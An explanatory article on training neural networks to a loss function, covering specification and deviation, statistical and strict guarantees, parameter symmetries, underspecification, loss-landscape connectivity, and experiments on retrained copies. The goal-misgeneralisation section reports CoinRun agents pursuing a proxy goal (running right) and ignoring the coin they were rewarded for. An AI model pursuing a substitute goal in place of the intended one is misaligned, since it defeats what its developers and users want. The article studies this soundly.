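# Aligning a very large neural network to a loss function: which solution training finds, and what can be guaranteed

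## What it means to align a network to a loss function

Aligning a neural network to a loss function means training it until its behaviour scores well under a formula, in the hope that a good score is also what people want. Engineers choose a formula whose value is lower for better behaviour, collect examples, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the network until that value is low. The formula can miss part of what people care about, and the network can do something other than what the formula rewards. Statistical learning theory and AI safety research study whether either failure can be ruled out for networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

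### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes a small one as

$$f(x; w) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(\langle u_j, x\rangle + b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ units takes a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ with weights $u_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, often one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights $a_j$. Without $\sigma$, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. The letter $w$ denotes all the $a_j$, $u_j$ and $b_j$, and a parameter setting is a choice of values for all of them.

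Large networks stack many such layers. The open-source driving model openpilot, which *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted to follow a route, has about 382 million parameters, 353 million of them in the part that processes camera images.

A loss function scores the network's output on an example, and lower is better. For a network that predicts a number, half the squared difference between prediction and correct answer is a common choice. Training works on the average over $N$ examples:

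$$\hat{L}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big).$$

The usual method is gradient descent. It starts from some parameter setting, works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \hat{L}(w_t).$$

Here $\nabla \hat{L}$ is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and $\eta$ is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch. Gao and colleagues' final training took 19,500 steps on batches of 128 examples.

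If the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, these steps provably approach its single lowest point at a known rate. A neural network's loss generally has valleys, saddles and many equivalent low points, so the proof does not apply, but large networks often reach zero training loss anyway.

### Training data, test data and other data

A low $\hat{L}$ means that the network does well on the examples it was trained on. People care more about the average loss over new examples of the same kind, which learning theorists call the population risk. Nobody can compute it exactly, so engineers hold some examples back from training as test data. The average loss on the test data is an estimate of the population risk, provided that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and that nobody has tuned the network on them.

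Test data does not settle behaviour on inputs of a different kind. Write $P$ for the distribution that produced the training and test data and $Q$ for the one the network meets in use. Zhao puts the relation as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $R$ is the average loss and $\Delta$ is the price of the change, or distribution shift. Testing on $P$ measures only the first term. Without assumptions nothing limits the second. Suppose some inputs never occur under $P$ but do occur under $Q$, and nothing ties the right answers on them to the right answers elsewhere. Two tasks can then produce identical training data and require opposite behaviour on the new inputs, and a method that sees only the training data must fail on at least one of them.

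A self-driving car can cause this shift itself, even on roads in its training data. Recordings of human driving cover only the situations the human driver got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that once the network is steering, its small errors move the car into positions that are not in the recordings, and the errors can compound.

### A driving network that imitates people

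The running example comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, the paper that proposes Aligned-PAC learning, a framework for checking a network against many separate requirements. A network receives camera images and the car's own motion, and outputs a probability for each path the car might take next. People want it to drive safely and comfortably. Nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so engineers train it to imitate human drivers instead. The loss on one moment of driving is

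$$\ell = -\log p_w(\text{path the human took} \mid \text{what the sensors recorded}),$$

which is low when the network gave the human's actual path a high probability.

On a wide road, a human may drift a little left or right, and either is fine. The network has to spread its probability over many harmless paths, and it incurs a small loss whenever the spread is slightly off. Suppose instead that a rare obstacle blocks the lane and the human steers around it. A network that assigns 50% probability to steering around the obstacle and 50% to hitting it has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on that frame, while one that assigns nearly 100% to steering around it has a loss near zero.

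Suppose Network A is better on wide roads, Network B is better in hazards, and one frame in 10,000 contains a hazard. A's coin-flip on hazard frames then adds about 0.00007 to its average loss. If A is better than B by only 0.001 on each ordinary frame, that gain is about fourteen times the loss added by hazards. The average loss therefore ranks A first, even though A is the network that hits things.

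People who build such systems are familiar with the arithmetic behind this thought experiment. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar et al., 2026) points out that if hard braking makes up 2% of the frames, it supplies a correspondingly small share of the training signal, although failing to brake does far more harm than a small error while cruising. The paper calls such failures "invisible to aggregate displacement error", the standard measure of how far the planned positions are from the human driver's.

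Measurements on real networks loosely fit this account. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) compared several imitation-trained planners over many training runs. Accuracy at imitating recorded drives improved steadily with training, but performance in a simulator that responds to the car's actions went up and down, and the planners that imitated best often did not drive best. The closest match to networks A and B comes from Gao and colleagues, who tried and dropped several variants, including one trained for longer to imitate human recordings. That variant had the best displacement error of its family but added more at-fault failures (collisions the car caused, or leaving the road) than the related variants did. The difference in its overall driving score was too small to resolve, and most of these variants had only one training run, so the evidence is only suggestive.

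Imitation is still a reasonable choice of loss. In the same project, training on human recordings alone raised openpilot's score on a simulated exam of 433 scenes from 0.377 to 0.766 out of 1, partly because the network also learned to follow a route. Driving can improve a lot as imitation loss falls before the two stop improving together, and the loss curve does not show where that happens.

### Specification and deviation

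There are two different demands one can make of such a network, and it helps to keep them apart.

Specification requires that people can write down a loss that captures what they want. The intended objective is what they want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The written loss and the data used to compute it together form a proxy for that objective. The proxy includes the data because a sound formula also fails on the wrong examples. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's illustration, a detector trained on cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand.

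Driving data has a similar gap, since recorded traffic contains very few emergencies. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) edited ordinary recordings so that another vehicle was on a collision course or blocking the way, and paired each scene with a safe response. After training on 100 such scenes alongside real ones, one planner's collision rate on a separate simulated benchmark fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. They also gave that planner new evasive manoeuvres to choose from, so the drop was not due to the data alone. A second planner improved substantially at matching the safe responses, but only modestly in the simulator.

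Deviation is the requirement that the trained network stay close to what the proxy rewards and do little else. The second part covers side effects, meaning behavior that the loss does not penalize. Gao and colleagues found a clear example in the simulator's steering controller, which is ordinary software, not a trained network. The controller is meant to keep the car at the planned positions, and its objective has no penalty on steering. In 32 of the 433 exam scenes, the plan required harder braking than the brakes could deliver, so the controller steered instead and spun the car. This could also be called a specification failure, since a complete objective would have penalized the steering. But no one can list every side effect in advance, so it is still useful to require a separate limit on how much a system's other behavior may change.

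Mild side effects can also matter. Sudhakar and colleagues gave rare braking and pulling away more weight in the loss, and trained their network to report traffic lights and stop lines. With these changes, the network overran the line at 6.8% of red lights, down from 7.3%, but stopped for no reason at 3.9% of green lights, up from 3.2%.

The two demands are independent, and the driving network can meet either one while failing the other.

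Many people roll slowly through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. A network that imitates human driving perfectly rolls through them as often as people do. Its deviation from the proxy is zero, but it breaks the law because the proxy was wrong. More data and better training would not help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that such a failure can remain even when estimation error and optimisation error are both zero.

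Suppose instead that the loss is specified perfectly, so that it weighs collisions, incomplete stops and discomfort in the right proportions in every condition the car will meet. Engineers can still compute it only on the scenes they have collected. A network with zero loss on all of those may deviate from the specified behavior elsewhere, for example by driving straight over the stop line at an oddly shaped junction that was not among them. The loss would have been very high there, had anyone computed it.

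*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how safety engineering handles both at once for medical devices and aircraft controls. Engineers define a target $A^*$, measure the error $|f(x) - A^*|$, and accept the system if the error stays under a justified threshold $\varepsilon$. Agarwal objects that alignment to human values in general has no agreed $A^*$, so there is nothing to measure the error against. That seems right for "drive safely and comfortably", but it is not true of every task. When the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the written criterion is the same as the desired outcome, so the specification demand is fully met.

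A specification guarantee is a proven limit on the gap between the written loss and the intended objective. A deviation guarantee is a proven limit on how far the trained network departs from the behavior the written loss specifies. Claiming that a network is safe requires some version of both.

### Statistical and strict guarantees

Guarantees also differ in how much they promise. A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability, given assumptions about how people sampled the data. The simplest one is a test-set calculation. Fix a network, run it on $N$ independently drawn scenes, and count failures. If $p$ is the true failure rate and $\hat{p}$ the observed one, Hoeffding's inequality gives

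$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 scenes, the observed rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. This margin does not depend on the size of the network. The network must be fixed before the test, so the formula does not apply to the training examples, which training used to choose the parameters. The result also concerns only the average over scenes. If one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, mishandling every hazard adds 0.01 percentage points to a car's failure rate, far less than this test can detect.

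A strict guarantee is a limit proved for every input in a stated set. Agarwal's example is a sorting procedure, which people trust because they can prove that it orders every admissible list, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. For a driving network, a strict guarantee might be that the planned braking stays above a given level for every image that differs from a particular image by at most a given amount in each pixel. The guarantee has no failure probability and does not depend on how often an input occurs, so it covers rare hazards in the set as fully as common scenes such as wide roads. Its weakness is that it covers only inputs in the set, which someone has to define mathematically. This is possible for "every image within a given distance of this image", but nobody can write down a definition of "every image with a pedestrian in it".

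### Many settings that fit the same data

Modern networks are typically overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Many different parameter settings then reach the same low loss. Each of these settings can be counted as a solution, or all the settings that compute the same function can be counted as one.

In an example adapted from Zhao, a model with two parameters predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single input, $(1, 2)$, whose correct answer is 1. The loss is zero whenever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, which infinitely many settings satisfy, including $(1, 0)$, $(0, \tfrac12)$ and $(-99, 50)$. All zero-loss settings make the same prediction on any input proportional to $(1, 2)$, so testing on such inputs cannot distinguish them. On the input $(1, 0)$, however, these three settings predict 1, 0 and $-99$.

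A driving network has hundreds of millions of parameters rather than two, and nobody can draw its set of solutions. *slt for ai safety* states the concern for AI systems in general. Two models that behave alike on everything their training specification covers may behave very differently in deployment, which is called underspecification. The training loss can't distinguish between solutions that all have zero loss, so Zhao asks, "which one does gradient descent find?" If some settings brake for a pedestrian in fog, others do not, and both fit the recorded driving equally well, then the loss and the data do not determine which kind training finds, and perhaps nothing else does either.

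## How many parameter settings compute the same thing

Two parameter settings can differ in every number and still give the same output for every input, or they can agree on the training data but differ on every other input. Both cases count as multiple solutions, so a large number of solutions means little for safety unless we know whether it is a count of parameter settings or of distinct functions.

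### Swapping, flipping and rescaling neurons

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\tanh(2x) + 5\tanh(x).$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The parameters are the incoming weights (2, 1) and the outgoing weights (3, 5). Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, changes the incoming weights to (1, 2) and the outgoing weights to (5, 3). This is a different point in parameter space, but the function is the same because only the order of the terms in the sum has changed.

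Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, replacing one neuron's weights 2 and 3 with −2 and −3 also leaves the output unchanged. Each of the two neurons allows this flip independently, so there are four choices of sign for each of the two neuron orders, or eight settings that compute the same function.

A layer of $n$ tanh neurons has $n! \times 2^n$ equivalent settings by the same reasoning. A layer of width 4,096, which is ordinary in a large language model, has about $10^{13{,}020}$ orderings. Sign flips would multiply that by about $10^{1{,}233}$, and the counts for different layers multiply together.

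A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For tanh networks that meet certain conditions, the only symmetries are swaps, sign flips and combinations of the two. The conditions exclude, for instance, a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, because its incoming weights could then change freely without affecting the function.

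Networks built from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, allow swaps but not sign flips. They have a continuous symmetry instead. For any $c > 0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

so one can multiply everything coming into a neuron by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. Doing this to every neuron in a layer scales that layer up and the next one down. Each hidden neuron has its own free factor, and each factor can take any positive value, so the equivalent settings now form a continuous family rather than a list.

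Where two linear layers follow each other with no nonlinear function in between, there is even more freedom. If the layers multiply their input by the matrices $W_1$ and then $W_2$, any invertible matrix $M$ gives

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)\,x.$$

With $h$ neurons between the layers, $M$ has $h^2$ free entries. Plain linear layers seldom come in pairs, but transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain something equivalent. Each attention head, the part that determines which words to draw information from, compares words using two matrices that affect the output only through their product. In the standard form that Zhao and colleagues analyse, this pair alone gives a head with 128 internal dimensions $128^2 = 16{,}384$ free directions.

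ReLU networks also have symmetries that depend on where in parameter space one is. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, give an example with seven parameters:

$$y = \sigma\big(e\,\sigma(ax+b) + f\,\sigma(cx+d) + g\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. If $d$ is negative and the other six parameters are positive, the graph of $y$ is flat, then slopes upward, then slopes upward more steeply. Five numbers describe it: the positions of two bends, two slopes and the height of the flat part. Seven parameters minus five numbers leaves two directions in which one can move without changing the function, and these are the two rescalings. With a different choice of signs, the outer ReLU hides one of the hidden neurons completely. Two numbers then describe the function, and five directions are free. Functions with more free directions tend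 to have a larger solution volume (the share of parameter space taken up by settings that behave alike) and a lower local learning coefficient, which measures how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks.

### Parameters minus constraints

Everything so far concerns parameter settings that agree on all inputs. The training loss depends only on outputs at the training inputs, and agreeing on those inputs is a much weaker condition.

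Suppose a network has $p$ parameters and has to produce $n$ specified numbers exactly. Each number is one equation that the parameters must satisfy. The two-parameter model with the single requirement $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ had a line of solutions, and a line has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version. For a network with smooth activation functions, squared-error loss, distinct training inputs and $p > n$,

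$$\dim\{w : \hat{L}(w) = 0\} = p - n$$

typically holds, provided that the set is not empty.

The idea behind the proof is that one equation usually defines a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, so the intersection of $n$ such surfaces usually has $p - n$ dimensions. This can fail if, for example, two surfaces touch without crossing. Cooper uses Sard's theorem to show that an arbitrarily small change to the target values removes any such exception. At a solution where the surfaces cross cleanly, the loss curves upward in $n$ directions and has zero curvature in the other $p - n$.

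Suppose a driving network the size of openpilot's, with 382 million parameters, fits 2.5 million recorded moments exactly. If each moment fixes 100 numbers (two coordinates for each of 50 future positions of the car), the parameters must satisfy 250 million equations. The zero-loss settings would then form a surface with 132 million dimensions.

The formula does not guarantee that a solution exists. Cooper proved existence for networks whose last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of training examples, which is far wider than in real networks. A follow-up paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), predicts, without proof, that solutions appear at much smaller widths. A loss of the form $-\log p_w$, as in the imitation example, can approach zero but generally cannot reach it. Language models also often have more data than parameters. In *Optimizer-Induced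 Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 30 and 50 million parameters on roughly 983 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token is something to predict, so $p - n$ is far below zero.

Even when there are more equations than parameters, the data may not determine the parameters, because many of the equations may be redundant. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured the freedom that remains in small ReLU networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their baseline network has 67,210 parameters. They analysed it on 10,000 images with ten outputs each, which gives 100,000 equations and, by simple counting, should leave nothing free. Yet between 16% and 64% of the dimensions in the second and third hidden layers were free, meaning that small changes to a layer along those dimensions left the outputs on those images exactly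 the same.

Most of this freedom in the second layer, and a good part of it in the third, arises because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for many images, so its incoming weights matter only for the images that activate it. Those weights can change in any direction that doesn't affect the neuron's output on those images, as long as the change is too small to activate it for others. Lanzillotta and Hofmann could not detect any exact freedom in networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but they found a similarly large set of directions that changed the outputs very little. The exact formula is therefore a poor guide to how freely a real network's weights can vary, and it can give too low an estimate.

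### Paths between separately trained networks

A set of solutions with many dimensions may still be disconnected. A simple example has two parameters that must satisfy $ab = 1$. Both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are solutions, but any continuous path between them passes through $a = 0$, where the product is 0 and the squared error is 1 for every value of $b$.

A spare neuron removes this obstacle. Suppose the requirement is $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 1$, and start from $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. Since $b_2 = 0$, $a_2$ can move to 1 without changing the sum. Then $b_2$ rises from 0 to 1 while $b_1$ falls from 1 to 0, keeping $b_1 + b_2 = 1$. With $b_1 = 0$, $a_1$ can move freely from 1 to −1. Finally, $b_2$ returns to 0 while $b_1$ goes from 0 to −1 at the same rate, which gives $a_1 = b_1 = -1$. The loss stays at zero along the whole path.

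Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved something similar for smooth activation functions. If a network has just enough neurons to fit its data, and its solution is unique apart from swaps of neurons, then its solutions are isolated points. With one hidden layer of width $r$, there are $r!$ of them. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all these points into a single connected set. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) has a related result for shallow ReLU networks trained to reproduce a target network. There are $n!$ isolated solutions when the network has the target's width $n$, and a continuum of solutions when it is wider.

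Neither result covers an arbitrary network on arbitrary data. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a two-neuron ReLU network has disconnected solutions, and two common variants of gradient descent, AdamW and Muon, favour different pieces. Any path between their solutions has a loss of at least ½ somewhere. They also prove that, in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, the zero-loss settings that satisfy the size limits associated with one of these methods form a single piece. But the sufficient width for Muon is four times the number of on-off patterns that a neuron can show across the training data, which can grow like $n^r$ for $n$ examples with $r$ independent input dimensions. With 1,000 examples and ten dimensions, $n^r$ is $10^{30}$. The evidence that solutions are connected in practical networks is therefore experimental.

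The usual experiment trains two networks from different random starts, draws a path between their parameter settings and measures the loss along it. The barrier is the most by which the loss on the path exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at its ends. A direct path between two networks usually has a high barrier, partly because their neurons are in different orders. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore applied symmetries to one network first, to bring its parameters into line with the other's without changing what it computes. Their barriers on test data, for straight paths, were:

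| Symmetries used to align the networks | Small image classifier (CIFAR-10 photographs) | Small GPT-2 language model (BookCorpus) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Swaps only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Swaps and rotations of the internal signal | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Much of the apparent distance between the networks was therefore due to symmetry. Zhang and colleagues removed most of the remaining barrier for GPT-2 by letting the path bend once and training the parameter setting at the bend. Across five text datasets, the average barrier between two models trained by the same method was 0.01 to 0.06, which is small next to losses of around 3.5. These models had about 30 million parameters, so it is still an open question whether the same holds at the scale of current commercial models.

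Networks on the same low-loss path can behave differently. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) deliberately collected solutions of different quality. Some came from ordinary training, some from a method that tends to generalise better, and some from a starting point chosen to make the network do badly on new data. All of them fitted the training data. With few exceptions, a path with one bend and near-zero training error joined each pair of solutions.

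Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss of models along a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. On text like the training data, the loss stayed close to the straight line between its end values. On text from a different source, it dipped below that line, an improvement that barely showed in the loss on familiar text.

### Which differences matter

The directions around a parameter setting can be sorted by what they change. Let $r_{\text{all}}$ be the number of independent directions in which the function changes for at least some input, and $r_{\text{data}}$ the number in which it changes on the training inputs. Then

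$$p = (p - r_{\text{all}}) + (r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{data}}) + r_{\text{data}}.$$

Moving in the $p - r_{\text{all}}$ directions does not change the function. The $r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{data}}$ directions change the function, but not its outputs on the training data. The remaining $r_{\text{data}}$ directions change the training outputs, so they can change the loss. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024) proves that, for ReLU networks with one output, parameter space near almost every setting splits into directions that change the outputs on a given finite set of inputs and directions that do not.

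Suppose the seven-parameter network has $a = b = c = e = g = 1$, $d = -1$ and $f = 2$, and the training inputs are −2, 0 and 2. The outputs are then 1, 2 and 6. The seven parameter directions fall into all three groups: two rescalings, two that change the function without affecting the training outputs, and three that change the training outputs. One way to move through the second group is to lower $b$ gradually from 1 to 0.5 while keeping $e = 1/b$ and $f = 4 - 2/b$. The training outputs stay the same, but the output at $x = 10$ falls from 30 to 22.

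Which of the settings that compute the same function on every input training finds makes no difference to present behaviour. The factorial numbers come from these settings. If one network brakes for a pedestrian in fog, so do all $10^{13{,}020}$ of its reordered copies, so testing one tests them all. The factorial also doesn't make a bad function more likely than a good one. A network that fails to brake has just as many reorderings, unless some of its neurons are duplicates, so the factor cancels when comparing the two.

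Two parameter settings can compute the same function now but respond differently to further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that even unlimited testing of a network's inputs and outputs cannot certify how the network will behave after a later update.

The more immediate problem is underspecification, in which settings that agree on the training data may differ elsewhere. Two driving networks, for instance, may differ in whether they brake in fog. Further training on the same loss gives no reason to move from one such setting to another. Zhao and colleagues also describe a looser case, in which a change to the parameters preserves only an average over the data. Individual outputs can then change even on training inputs, as long as the changes cancel out in the average.

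Even with many free directions, the networks may not differ in ways that matter. Some directions may change the output only for images no camera would record, or change it by a negligible amount. More varied data also reduces the number of free directions, because each new independent equation removes one. Grigsby and colleagues show that, for suitably well-behaved ReLU networks, a finite set of inputs can be varied enough that every nearby setting with the same outputs on those inputs computes the same function. They think a training set is unlikely to be this varied when it is small compared with the number of parameters. Even if it is, the result covers only nearby settings, and a distant one may still fit the same data but compute a different function.

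## Networks that pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere

Counting free directions shows that many networks can fit the same data, but not whether their behaviour differs noticeably. To find out, researchers usually train a network several times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They check that the resulting networks do equally well on ordinary test data, then compare them on stress tests, which probe behaviour that those data do not cover.

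### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for networks that classify photographs, medical images and text. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution $P$. With $R_P$ for the average loss on $P$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, these networks form the set

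$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R_P(f) \le \min_g R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}.$$

The researchers' simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. It equals 0.25 both for $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 4$ and for $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 20$. Yet the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 53% with the second. The pair that gradient descent returns depends on the value of $D$ it starts from.

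Networks can also fail on new inputs because relying on a misleading clue improves their performance on the training data. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network can learn to look for the ink. All the retrained copies should then fail in much the same way. If they fail to different degrees, the training data did not determine how the networks would behave on those inputs.

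D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier (fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower task). The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
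| The same photographs, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| The same photographs, contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the stress test.

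The same researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting networks matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For many occupations, the stress test checked whether a network rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks. Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, but for networks that classify skin conditions, chance could explain most of the variation across skin types.

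McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, a network should recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A network that looks only at which words the two sentences share gets all of these pairs wrong. The pairs were part of a stress test with six main categories. Nearly all the variation came from the category that includes them, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five.

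*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues later analyzed the same 100 networks. They grouped the networks by whether a low-loss path joined them, which essentially separated those that relied on shared words from those that used grammar. Their paths were straight, so the result is compatible with the bent paths that Pittorino and colleagues found between good and bad image classifiers.

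### Agents that ran past the coin

Retrained copies can also all make the same mistake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward.

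When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for something other than the rewarded goal. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall next to the usual coin position, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

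The raw success rate hides much of this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of levels with the coin moved, only slightly more than the 55.5% for an agent that ignores the coin and bumps into it by chance.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it appeared. But in a maze game with cheese near one corner as the reward, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training. The remedy also requires someone to know which two goals the training data fail to distinguish.

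The failures were consistent across random seeds, so a lack of variation between copies does not rule out underspecification. Training may consistently favour one of the solutions that fit, and that solution may be the wrong one. Variation between copies is still good evidence of underspecification.

### Two rules for brackets

It is easier to see which solution a network has learned when the possible solutions are known in advance. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. For a string of length $n$, let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$. The two rules are:

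- Equal-Count accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested accepts it if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree.

| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `()))` | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |

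In the last string, the third bracket closes a bracket that was never opened, since $o(3) = 1$ and $c(3) = 2$. Li and colleagues trained 270 networks and tested each on 1,000 strings of this kind. The networks differed in their number of layers, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like the training ones.

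| Behaviour on the disputed strings | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Equal-Count exactly | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Follows Nested on at least 90% | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Looks only at the first bracket | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 11 | 75 | 72 |

All 270 networks passed the ordinary test, but only three followed Nested on every disputed string. An engineer who wanted a checker for properly nested brackets would have had about a 1% chance of getting a network that followed the right rule. Li and colleagues describe the results as clusters around a few rules. That description fits the one-layer networks well, but most of the deeper ones matched neither rule exactly.

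The 18 networks that looked only at the first bracket of unfamiliar strings must have used a better rule on familiar ones, because looking only at the first bracket would fail on half of the rejected strings in the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the first-bracket rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. If so, a network's behaviour on new inputs need not extend the rule it follows on familiar ones.

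Here too, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often moved the score on disputed strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in some cases by over 90. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained one three-layer design 100 times on the original data. Most copies learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. Wang and Murfet then changed which rule the networks learned by choosing the training strings.

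Li and colleagues could partly predict how a network would treat the disputed strings by inspecting it on familiar ones. They looked for attention heads that tracked where a bracket closes too early. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the disputed strings, but the check found no such head in about a third of the networks that rejected that many. The check worked because the researchers already knew which two rules to tell apart.

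### Behaviour, dynamics and weights

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes retrained copies more or less alike in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The four tasks came from neuroscience: remembering the last signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and tracking position from speed and direction. They usually trained 50 copies per condition, all to a similar final loss, and measured the differences between them in three ways.

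For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and took the standard deviation of the copies' losses. For dynamics, they compared how the internal states evolve over time. For weights, they measured the distance between two matrices of recurrent weights after finding the neuron order that brings them closest:

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{P}\,\lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P\rVert_F.$$

Here $P$ runs over all reorderings of the neurons, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The minimum removes differences that come only from reordering neurons, but not those from sign flips, which also leave a tanh network's function unchanged. Some of the measured distance may therefore not reflect a difference in function.

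| As this increases | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | more alike | more alike | more varied |
| Feature learning | more varied | more alike | more varied |
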